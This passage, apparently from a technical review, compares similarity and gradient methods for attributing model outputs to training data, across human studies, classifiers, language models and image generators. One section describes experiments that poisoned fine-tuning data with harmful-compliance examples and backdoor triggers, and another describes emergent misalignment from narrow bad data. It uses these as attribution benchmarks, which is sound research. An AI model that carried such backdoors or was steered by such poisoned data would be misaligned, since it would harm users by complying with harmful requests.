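The bird study shows that displaying only supporting examples, as filtering by label does, makes errors hard to notice. The study had no group that saw predictions without examples, so it doesn't show whether five images of the predicted species are worse than none.

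### When the model got the neighbours wrong too

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) let the examples come from any class. Half of their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Participants first decided 16 cases alone, then decided the same cases again with the model's prediction. For half the cases they also saw the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it. For the other half they saw the weights of the input features.

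| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With two nearest examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The model was right on 62.5 percent of these cases, so people with examples did better than the model or people alone. Copying the label of the nearest example would have been right about 60 percent of the time, so the participants must have reasoned about the examples.

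Above all, participants noticed whether the model had misclassified the similar examples. Across the two tasks, the published counts include 78 decisions in which a participant saw examples beside a wrong prediction. When the model had also been wrong about both examples, participants reached the right answer in 20 of 23 decisions, compared with only 9 of 33 when it had been right about both. In the cases where the model's prediction was correct, it had never misclassified both examples, so this warning caused no false alarms.

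The study was small and exploratory, and most participants had experience with machine learning. It used random forests and found neighbours by comparing input features, not latent representations, but the same display would work for a neural network.

Filtering by label would probably remove many of these warnings, because it drops the training examples that the model misclassifies as the predicted class.

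### Medical images and signals

Most of the medical evidence concerns explanations in general rather than similar examples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. In one of these studies, which used example-based explanations, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent, a much smaller gain than in the income and profession tasks.

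*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of presenting a network's output to clinicians. Probabilities for all the diagnoses worked better than similar images retrieved from a collection. Like the five species in the bird study, a list of probabilities shows which other answers are plausible, and takes less effort to read. Faulty AI support misled clinicians at every level of experience.

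Results were more favourable to neighbours in a study of heartbeats. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested an interface that shows an electrocardiogram's nearest neighbours individually and in aggregate. It helped 14 physicians relate the model's uncertainty to medically relevant factors more than a display of feature importance did. The interface also let them edit the input and watch the output change, so the benefit may not have come from the neighbours alone.

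Some newer medical systems compare parts of an image with learned prototypes instead of whole training images. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists scored five benign and five malignant prototypes from a network for breast scans, and generally found the benign ones more clinically acceptable. These scores don't show whether the prototypes improve a diagnosis.

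### Does an example of another class drive people away?

Hanawa and colleagues based the identical class test on the assumption that users will lose trust in a model if its prediction of "cat" is explained with a picture of a dog. Dodge makes a similar argument about explanations that contradict the predictions they are meant to support. In an earlier experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, he and his colleagues explained each prediction by the number of people in the training data with identical features and the share of them who had reoffended. For 16 percent of the test cases, fewer than half of the matching people in the training data had the label the model predicted.

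Participants in that experiment judged case-based explanations the least fair of four kinds, and Dodge cites another study with the same result. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. This is direct evidence that people dislike mixed neighbours, but the objection is a good one because the evidence for that prediction was weak. Showing only the people who had reoffended would have made the same decision look fairer.

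The class test is based on research on algorithm aversion, but that research was about people who saw an algorithm make errors, not people who saw an odd example beside a prediction. Kenny and colleagues' results are consistent with this distinction, since trust fell as the error rate rose, whether or not people saw examples.

However, the bird study shows that examples from other classes can warn people of errors, and the study of incomes and professions shows that mislabelled neighbours can too. The bird study also partly supports the opposing view, because users who saw several species rejected 20 percent of the right predictions, compared with 9 percent in the other group. This is a real loss, though these users were doubting individual predictions rather than refusing to use the model. Nguyen and colleagues warn that lower confidence could be harmful when decisions are urgent. None of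 these experiments followed users for long enough to see whether they stopped using a model.

The two sides partly have different displays in mind. Participants in the bird study always saw four alternatives, even when the network was almost certain. An unfiltered list of neighbours contains other classes only where the classes mix in latent space, which is where a warning is most useful. A compromise would be to show one example from each class to which the network gives at least 1 percent probability. Nguyen and colleagues used this threshold to speed up a separate program that re-ranks the network's predictions, and it left an average of about 2.5 classes per photograph. They did not test the threshold with people.

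The labels and layout also matter. A picture of a dog looks like a mistake under the heading "similar images, therefore cat", but under "the network also considered dog" it answers a question the user may well have.

### Useful to people or faithful to the model

The users in the bird study did better because of what they learned about birds. A field guide to the same five species might have helped them just as much without containing any information about the network. So an experiment that measures whether people reach the right answer can't show that the examples explain the prediction.

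Faithful neighbours can even be harmful. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked lay people to tell butterflies from moths and healthy chest X-rays from ones showing pneumonia. Participants saw one labelled training image from each class and no prediction. One set of neighbours came from the embeddings of an ordinary classifier that was about 97 percent accurate on both tasks. Another set came from a network trained both to classify the images and to match people's judgments of which of two images looked more like a third.

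| Images shown | Butterfly or moth | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Random image from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, human-aligned network | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest of predicted class, farthest of other, ordinary network | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest of predicted class, farthest of other, human-aligned network | 97.8% | 90.0% |

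On the insects, the ordinary network's neighbours helped people less than random images did. They accurately reflected its latent space, but people compare pictures by eye. When participants compared the two networks' neighbours from the same class as the test image, they judged the human-aligned network's to be closer to it only 53 percent of the time. That preference is too small to explain a gap of 35 points, so most of the gap probably arose because the ordinary network's pictures from the other class looked too much like the test image.

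The last two rows show how easily the choice of examples can steer people. Pairing a close example of the predicted class with a distant one of the other class raised people's accuracy with both networks, because the prediction was nearly always right. When the prediction is wrong, the same pairing pushes people towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues used it only to test the embeddings and advise against using it in practice.

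They also reject classifying with one network and retrieving examples with another that matches human vision better, which they call persuasion rather than justification. Their human-aligned network does both jobs, so the neighbours come from the latent space used to make the prediction. That doesn't establish that the neighbours influenced the prediction, and people may not notice this. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, participants readily understood similar examples. One remarked that these reveal little about how the system decides, but the researchers found that participants made up a decision process for themselves by comparing the examples.

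## What changes when the model generates text or images?

The participants in these experiments could usually compare a neighbour's label with the predicted class. A language model instead outputs a token (a word or part of one) or a response of many tokens, neither of which has such a label. An explanation has to show why the model produced that text rather than another.

### The missing class term, one token at a time

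A language model generates text one token at a time, and each step is a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes. Let $h_t$ be the last-layer embedding just before token $y_t$. The output layer and the softmax turn $h_t$ into probabilities $p_t$ over the vocabulary. The residual $r_t$ is defined as in a classifier, with $y_t$ as the label.

The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too. At the output layer, the dot product between the gradients of a test text and a training text (marked with a prime) is

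$$\sum_t \sum_u (r_t^\top r'_u)\,(h_t^\top h'_u)$$

This is the classifier's formula, applied once to every pair of a test token and a training token. Writing out the first factor shows which pairs matter:

$$r_t^\top r'_u = [y_t = y'_u] - p_t(y'_u) - p'_u(y_t) + \sum_c p_t(c)\,p'_u(c)$$

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so in most pairs the tokens differ and the model gave most of its probability to different words at the two positions. These pairs contribute almost nothing. The factor is never negative when the tokens are the same. It is usually negative when they differ but the model gave both tokens substantial probability at both positions.

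Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives 60 percent to "Canberra", 30 percent to "Sydney" and 10 percent to "Melbourne". (Assume that each name is a single token.) One training sentence is about the capital and ends in "Canberra", for which the model's probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in the same order. Another is about the largest city and ends in "Sydney", with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. For the last word of each sentence, the scores are:

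| Training sentence | Embedding similarity | Gradient product for "Canberra" | Gradient product for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, ends in "Canberra" | 0.90 | +0.17 | −0.28 |
| Largest city, ends in "Sydney" | 0.80 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

As with the wolf and the fox, the gradient products change sign when the answer being explained changes, and embedding similarity stays the same.

These gradients are harder to store than a classifier's. An output-layer gradient has one number for each pair of vocabulary token and embedding dimension. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that is 131 million numbers for each training text, so researchers compress the gradients or compute them for only a small part of the model.

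### Embedding the prompt, the response or both

A similarity method for text first has to choose which text to embed. If it embeds only the prompt, it uses the embedding from which the model computes the probabilities of the response's first token. The model then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, but the embedding is the same whichever token it picks, so a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt get the same list of training texts. A classifier's embedding, by contrast, at least determines the predicted class.

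Embedding the prompt and response together makes the score depend on the output. The usual choice is the embedding at the last token, which the model computes with the whole response as input. But training shapes that embedding to predict what comes next, so it need not retain information about every earlier word. A training text that gives the opposite answer to the same question can also have a very similar embedding. If the model answers "Canberra" and a training text answers the same prompt with "Sydney", the two texts differ in one word. At that word, the residuals in the example above have a dot product of −0.44, so the training text counts against the answer, but a similarity score would probably rank it near the top.

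Another option is to average the embeddings over all tokens. For a test text of $T$ tokens and a training text of $T'$ tokens, the dot product of the two averages is

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t\Bigr)^{\!\top}\Bigl(\frac{1}{T'}\sum_u h'_u\Bigr) = \frac{1}{TT'}\sum_t\sum_u h_t^\top h'_u$$

This is the double sum above with every residual product replaced by the same constant, so a pair of commas has the same weight as a pair of tokens that state the answer.

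A gradient method can focus on one part of the output by comparing it with an alternative. In a method they call influence contrast, Sindlinger and colleagues compute a training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtract its influence on a version with "herself". This corresponds to asking "why wolf and not fox?". Similarity scores can be subtracted in the same way, but only if the embedding includes the word that differs. If it covers only the shared beginning, the difference is zero for every training sentence.

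### Hidden states against influence functions

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that similarity did far better than gradient methods, even without the residuals. They fine-tuned the chat models Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model. For each test prompt, they ranked the fine-tuning examples separately by the similarity of their last token's final-layer embedding to the prompt's, by two approximations of influence functions, and by the plain gradient dot product.

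They ran three kinds of test:

- **Harmful data.** They mixed 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests into 20, 60 or 230 harmless examples. The fine-tuned model then complied with a new harmful request, and the top-ranked example had to be a harmful one.
- **Categories.** The test prompt and the top-ranked example had to share an emotion, a way of transforming a sentence or a type of arithmetic problem.
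- **Backdoors.** Some fine-tuning prompts ended in a trigger phrase that taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The top-ranked example had to contain the same trigger as the test prompt.

The table gives the percentage of test prompts whose top-ranked example was of the right kind. The gradient columns show the best of the three gradient methods.

| Test | Chance | Llama 2: gradients | Llama 2: similarity | Mistral: gradients | Mistral: similarity |
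|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 20 of 40 | 50 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful, 20 of 250 | 8 | 7.3 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |
| Five emotions | 20 | 33.2 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 92.2 |
| Ten sentence transformations | 10 | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Ten arithmetic types | 10 | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Five backdoor triggers | about 17 | 42.6 | 100 | 20.0 | 95.7 |

In every row, an example counts as correct if it belongs to the same category as the prompt. This is the identical class test again, and it suits similarity well. The model has to represent which task it is performing to predict the next word, so examples of one task tend to lie close together. A method that compared only the wording could probably match some of the categories too, since all the arithmetic problems of one type follow a single template with different numbers.

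The harmful examples are a partial exception, because there is evidence that they caused the behaviour as a group. Llama 2 complied with 0.5 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.5 percent after fine-tuning on the mixed data. So a harmful example at the top of the list does come from the group that caused the behaviour, but the test doesn't show whether that example mattered more than the other 19.

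Results further down the list were also weaker than the top-ranked examples suggest. With 230 harmless examples included, only 16 percent of Mistral's 20 nearest examples, or about three, were harmful.

Li and colleagues pooled each method's top-ranked examples for all test prompts and fine-tuned a model on each pool, so their retraining did not test individual explanations. For emotions and sentence transformations, the pools chosen by similarity gave higher accuracy than those chosen by gradients, while for arithmetic all pools did about as well as the full training set. A pool does well if it covers all the categories, and a method that keeps returning the same few examples produces a narrow pool. The result therefore confirms that the gradient rankings were poor, but it doesn't show that similarity finds the examples on which a given response depends.

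#### Why the gradient methods did so badly

With 230 harmless examples, two of the gradient methods put a harmful example first for at most 0.3 percent of Llama 2's test prompts, compared with 8 percent expected from random choice. A result that far below chance suggests that the same harmless examples came first almost every time, much as a few examples with long gradients dominated the rankings in the image classifiers. The published formulas do not normalise the gradients, and the comparison did not include gradient cosine.

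One of the other reasons Li and colleagues give concerns the curvature matrix $H$, which an influence function has to invert. In practice, researchers first add a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. Li and colleagues argue that for a large model with few curved directions, the inverse is then close to $I/\lambda$, which leaves little more than the plain gradient product. This is true in the flat directions, but in a direction with a curvature of 1 and with $\lambda = 0.1$, the inverse is 0.91 and the approximation is 10. Training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions, so the argument doesn't show that the curvature correction is unimportant.

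They also object that influence functions measure changes in the parameters, which may not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This comparison considers only how far the parameters moved. An influence function also takes into account the direction in which they moved, because it multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss, so two changes of equal length can have opposite effects.

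### How far do the methods agree?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether similarity and gradient methods select much the same training texts, in which case the choice between them would matter little. They used 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate text models, or overlapping words. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and a benchmark for tracing facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the scores each method gave to 1,000 training documents.

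One of their measures is how accurately one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. For each test input, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a logistic regression to make this prediction. Guessing would be right half the time. The accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods of the same family, though two gradient methods reached only 0.56 on the general instructions. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only between word-overlap and embedding methods.

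Rank correlations between gradient and embedding methods were negligible, lower than the modest ones that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found for BERT. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared influence functions with word matching, which uses no latent space. On a model with one billion parameters, the two methods shared 11 percent of their top 100 documents.

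The pairwise measure can hide the problem of the missing sign, because its regression fits a separate weight for each test input and this weight can be negative. A ranking in exactly the opposite order therefore counts as perfect agreement. This may explain why plain gradient scores predicted the pairwise choices of influence functions well although the two methods had almost no rank correlation. Their rankings could match for some test inputs and be roughly reversed for others. A user who substituted one method for the other would then sometimes mistake opponents for proponents.

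Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 pairs of neighbour lists. In mathematics and code, the methods tended to agree on texts with the same structure, such as a similar way of breaking a problem into steps. Word matching often paired texts that shared a prompt template. Gradients, internal states and text embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. In both kinds of text, the model gives a standard response instead of solving a task.

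The study measures agreement between methods, not their accuracy. When a gradient method and a similarity method disagree, only a test against retraining can show which is more accurate.

### Embeddings trained to predict retraining

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 100 random subsets of each of four datasets. The datasets included FLAN, a collection of 66 language tasks, and SafeRLHF, whose examples are labeled safe or unsafe. They computed the linear datamodeling score from the losses of the retrained models and checked how often the top-ranked training example came from the same category as the test example.

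| Method | Retraining, average of four datasets | Retraining, FLAN | Retraining, SafeRLHF | Same category, FLAN | Same category, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's last-layer states | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| GTE-Small | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 51% | 91% |
| LoGra | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 85% | 83% |
| AirRep | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 86% | 87% |

GTE-Small is a separate model that embeds texts by meaning, and LoGra approximates influence functions using compressed gradients scaled to length 1. AirRep is the method Sun and colleagues propose.

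On FLAN, GTE-Small found an example of the right task for half of the test examples, whereas guessing among 66 tasks would rarely succeed. But its scores were almost useless for predicting the effects of retraining. The model's own last-layer states, which did very well in the tests by Li and colleagues, were no better. A method can therefore reliably find examples of the right category and still be of little use for predicting how the model would respond to different training data.

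LoGra's 85 percent on FLAN also suggests that gradient methods can find the right category in language models if their gradients are normalised. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so normalisation may not be the only reason LoGra did better than the gradient methods Li and colleagues tested.

#### How AirRep works

AirRep keeps the form of a similarity score but learns the embedding from the results of retraining. Sun and colleagues started with GTE-Small and trained it in four steps:

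1. They drew 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 training examples each.
2. They fine-tuned the language model on each subset.
3. They recorded each fine-tuned model's loss on a set of held-out examples.
4. They adjusted the embeddings so that, of two subsets, the one whose model had the lower loss on a held-out example also got the higher score for that example.

Let $e_x$ be the embedding of a test example and $e_i$ that of training example $i$. The score of a whole subset $S$ is a weighted sum of dot products:

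$$\tau(x, S) = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, e_x^\top e_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp|e_x^\top e_i|}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp|e_x^\top e_j|}$$

The weights give more influence to the few examples with large scores, whether positive or negative, and reduce the noise from hundreds of irrelevant ones. The dot products can be negative, so AirRep can represent opponents. Its training target is the loss on a particular response, which encourages it to take the response into account.

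Training the embedding without these weights raised the average score from 0.08 to 0.20. Adding the weights and training them together with the embedding raised it to 0.26. When Sun and colleagues added similar weights to GTE-Small or LoGra without further training, the scores hardly improved. For ranking single examples, the fairer comparison with LoGra is therefore 0.20 against 0.18, a much smaller lead than in the headline figures. AirRep also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of prediction that the test measures, although on different data.

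AirRep processes training examples nearly 100 times faster than LoGra, but it first requires thousands of small fine-tuning runs. A version trained from scratch on about 100,000 examples is enough to match LoGra at a similar embedding size. Sun and colleagues estimate that this version saves time overall when there are more than about 475,000 examples to score.

AirRep was trained only on results from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but it did about as well as the best gradient methods when applied to versions with up to seven billion parameters. This makes it practical, but it has the same limitation as the MoCo neighbours of images. AirRep ranks training examples the same way for a given response, whichever model produced it, so it can't explain why two models respond differently to the same prompt.

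### Replacing the response with a concept

Putting the exact response back into the score can cause a different problem. A response contains many incidental details, but someone investigating a model often cares about a general trait that the response displays. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuned model that answers a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech law. When they grouped the training texts by topic, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to topics such as legal terms and tax relief, which matched the wording of the response rather than its violence.

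Concept Influence addresses this by explaining a direction in latent space. Researchers can find a direction $v$ for a trait, for example by comparing the model's activations when it does and doesn't display the trait. If $a(x)$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer, the dot product $v^\top a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the loss on the response in the influence formula with the gradient of this dot product. The score then estimates how a training example affects the trait rather than the probability of one particular text. For the revenge question, the highest-scoring topics became oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

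Kowal and colleagues then derive two faster scores. They first replace the curvature matrix with the identity and leave out the terms that describe how the activations depend on the parameters. What remains is the dot product of $v$ with the loss gradient at the chosen layer. They approximate this gradient by comparing the activations for two responses to the training prompt $x_i$: the response $y_i$ in the training data, and the response $\hat{y}_i$ that the model would have given before training. The result is the projection difference:

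$$v^\top\bigl[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\bigr]$$

Dropping the second term leaves the vector filter, $v^\top a(x_i, y_i)$.

The vector filter is a dot-product similarity score in which the concept direction replaces the test embedding. It drops a term from the projection difference that plays much the same role as the predicted probability in $[y_i = c] - p_{ic}$. If the model would already have given an evil answer to a training prompt, training on another evil answer changes it little. In that case the projection difference is small, but the vector filter is large. The derivation is loose because the quantities it leaves out may not be small, so the case for either score depends mainly on experiments.

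#### Removing data and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. For each method, they removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Another language model then rated how evil the retrained model's responses were, from 0 to 100.

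Concept Influence separated the harmful from the harmless data best. The fast scores did better than ordinary influence functions where the bad data resembled the bad behaviour, as with extreme opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. A wrong sum has nothing evil about it, so its activations probably don't point in the evil direction, even though training on it can push the model that way. A score that uses only activations measures how closely an example resembles a trait, so it can miss examples that cause the trait without resembling it.

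They also tested the methods on a real dataset of conversations between people and assistants. Fine-tuning a base model on all of it raised the model's score on a multi-turn conversation test from 38 to 67, and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest also gave a conversation score of 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. These ratings are all very low on a 100-point scale, so the gain in safety is small in absolute terms. The filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to invert the curvature matrix.

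### Retrieval that doesn't claim to be causal

The model built by Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B, has concept directions in its architecture. Just before the output layer, it splits the embedding into a part made of named concepts $\hat{k}$, a part made of unnamed concepts $\hat{u}$ and a remainder $\varepsilon$. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

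$$s_y = w_y^\top \hat{k} + w_y^\top \hat{u} + w_y^\top \varepsilon$$

A concept's contribution therefore depends on which token we want to explain, as the class term requires. The model's method for attributing text to training data has no class term. It passes a chunk of the generated text through the model, averages the embeddings over the tokens and searches for the nearest chunks of training text. Madsen and colleagues call it "a scalable proxy for influence", not a causal account.

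The search describes Steerling-8B's latent space only indirectly, because a different model produced the embeddings of the training text in the index. A small network translates Steerling-8B's embedding into that model's space, and the search returns the chunks closest to the translation. The results depend on the other model and the quality of the translation as well as on Steerling-8B.

Madsen and colleagues checked the search by looking up 1,000 chunks that were already in the index. The chunk itself was among the top ten results in 96.8 percent of cases, so the compressed index, which still takes up 808 gigabytes, loses little accuracy compared with an exact search. This check doesn't cover the translation or whether the retrieved chunks affected the output.

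### When the generated image is embedded

An image generator outputs a picture, so a similarity method can embed that picture and look for the nearest training pictures. The list of neighbors then depends completely on the output, and two different pictures generated from the same prompt get different lists. The embedding usually comes from a separate image model, such as CLIP or DINOv2, so two generators that produced the same picture would get the same list, even if they had learned to produce it from different training images.

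Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, pointed out that visual similarity is not the same as influence, and looked for a way to tell which embeddings are better suited to attribution. They could not retrain a large generator for every training image, so they took a trained one, Stable Diffusion, and fine-tuned it on a single picture of an object or a few pictures in one style, which took about six minutes. The added pictures must have influenced the images then generated with the new object or style, so a good embedding should place those pictures closer to the generated image than other training images are.

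They produced over 18,000 fine-tuned models and four million images in this way, then used them to train an extra layer on top of existing embeddings. As with AirRep, the embedding learns from cases where the researchers know the cause. But this kind of fine-tuning is meant to make the generator imitate the added pictures, so the test favours visual similarity. A training image that helped the original generator learn how shadows fall may have influenced thousands of outputs that don't resemble it.

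#### Removing a whole class or style

More recent studies compare similarity directly with removing data. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on CIFAR-10. They then trained ten more models from scratch, each without one of the ten classes. For each of 2,048 generated images, they determined which missing class most reduced the image's probability. They used a standard lower bound on the probability because the exact value takes too much computation. They repeated the experiment with 320 images from a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 16 artistic styles, removing one style at a time and fine-tuning again from the same starting model.

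The similarity method averages the CLIP cosine between the generated image and all training images in a group. GUDA, the method that Murata and colleagues propose, makes the full model unlearn one group at a time with a short fine-tuning run and measures how the same bound changes. The table shows how often each method's top group matched the result of retraining:

| Method | CIFAR-10 classes | Time | Artistic styles | Time |
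|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | | 6% | |
| CLIP similarity | 66% | under 1 minute | 34% | under 1 minute |
| GUDA | 73% | 2 hours | 46% | 9 hours |
| Best other method tested | 72% | 35 hours | 5% | 159 hours |
| Retraining | | 208 hours | | 46 hours |

DAS, the best other method on CIFAR-10, uses gradients to estimate the influence of individual images. Another gradient method, D-TRAK, reached 61 percent, below CLIP similarity, and TRAK was close to chance.

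Similarity did well on CIFAR-10, probably because the classes look different from one another. If a generated image shows a horse, the horses in the training set are the obvious group it might depend on. Artistic styles overlap, and the nearest style was the most influential one for only a third of the pictures. All methods ranked the groups below the top one poorly, with average rank correlations of at most 0.27.

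Murata and colleagues trained only one model for each missing class, so some disagreements may reflect the randomness of training. Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained a flow-matching model, which learns a velocity that carries random noise along a path to a finished image, on 28,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They then divided the photographs into 12 clusters by their DINOv2 embeddings and retrained the model without each cluster in turn, using five random seeds. Starting from the same noise every time, they measured how far the generated image moved in the model's latent space, and counted the cluster whose removal moved it furthest as the most influential.

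Models retrained with different seeds agreed on the most influential cluster only 25 percent of the time, when chance would be 8 percent. A method that matched one set of retrained models perfectly would therefore usually disagree with the next set. Averaging over the five seeds gives a steadier target, and every method scored higher against it:

| Method | Agreement with one seed | Agreement with the average of five seeds |
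|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8% | 8% |
| Gradient similarity | 25% | 33% |
| CLIP similarity to cluster centre | 28% | 43% |
| Weights from the ideal flow | 30% | 48% |
| DINOv2 similarity to cluster centre | 32% | 52% |

Similarity came first, although it does not use the generator. DINOv2 had also defined the clusters, which might have given it an unfair advantage, so Briq and colleagues formed the clusters with CLIP instead and retrained with one seed. Agreement fell to 18 percent for DINOv2 and 15 percent for CLIP. Part of the original result therefore came from the choice of clusters, but DINOv2 remained slightly ahead.

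A second generator worked in a latent space designed to compress and reconstruct images. Distances in that space found the most influential cluster for 19 percent of images, compared with 34 percent for DINOv2. There is a good argument for using a classifier's own embeddings, because its logits are a linear function of them. That argument doesn't apply to a generator's latent space, where small distances may mean only that two images have similar pixels.

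#### A generator that averages its training images

The weights from the ideal flow come from a formula for the best possible velocity on a finite training set. At time $t$, which runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the finished image, the velocity at point $x$ is

$$v(x,t) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \frac{x_i - x}{1-t}, \qquad \lambda_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - t\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Each training image $x_i$ pulls the generated image towards itself, more strongly the closer $x$ is to a scaled copy of $x_i$. If there are two training images and the squared distances from $x$ to their scaled copies are 1 and 2, their weights halfway along the path are 88 and 12 percent. At $t = 0.9$, the same distances would give the closer image practically all the weight.

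For this ideal model, similarity exactly describes how the training images combine to form the output, much as Representer Points split a logit into contributions from training examples. But an ideal model would only reproduce its training images. A real network produces new ones because it departs from the formula, and the similarity weights don't capture those departures. Briq and colleagues bring in some information about the network by evaluating the formula along the path the trained network took, but in their tests this did slightly worse than comparing the finished image with the cluster centres.

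#### Two separate faults

Embedding similarity in a classifier has two separate faults. It ignores the output, and it doesn't estimate what would happen without a training example. With image generators, a similarity measure can use the output and still have the second fault. In the experiment by Murata and colleagues, similarity between finished images, which depends only on the output, missed the most influential style for two thirds of the pictures. The GTE-Small results on FLAN show the same gap between similarity and influence for text.

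A causal measurement can also lack the information that the class term supplies. Briq and colleagues measure how much a generated face changes when a cluster is missing from the training data, but not how it changes. If the face has a faint smile, removing one cluster might broaden the smile and removing another might erase it. If both removals change the image by the same amount, the two clusters count as equally influential, although only the second contributed to the smile.
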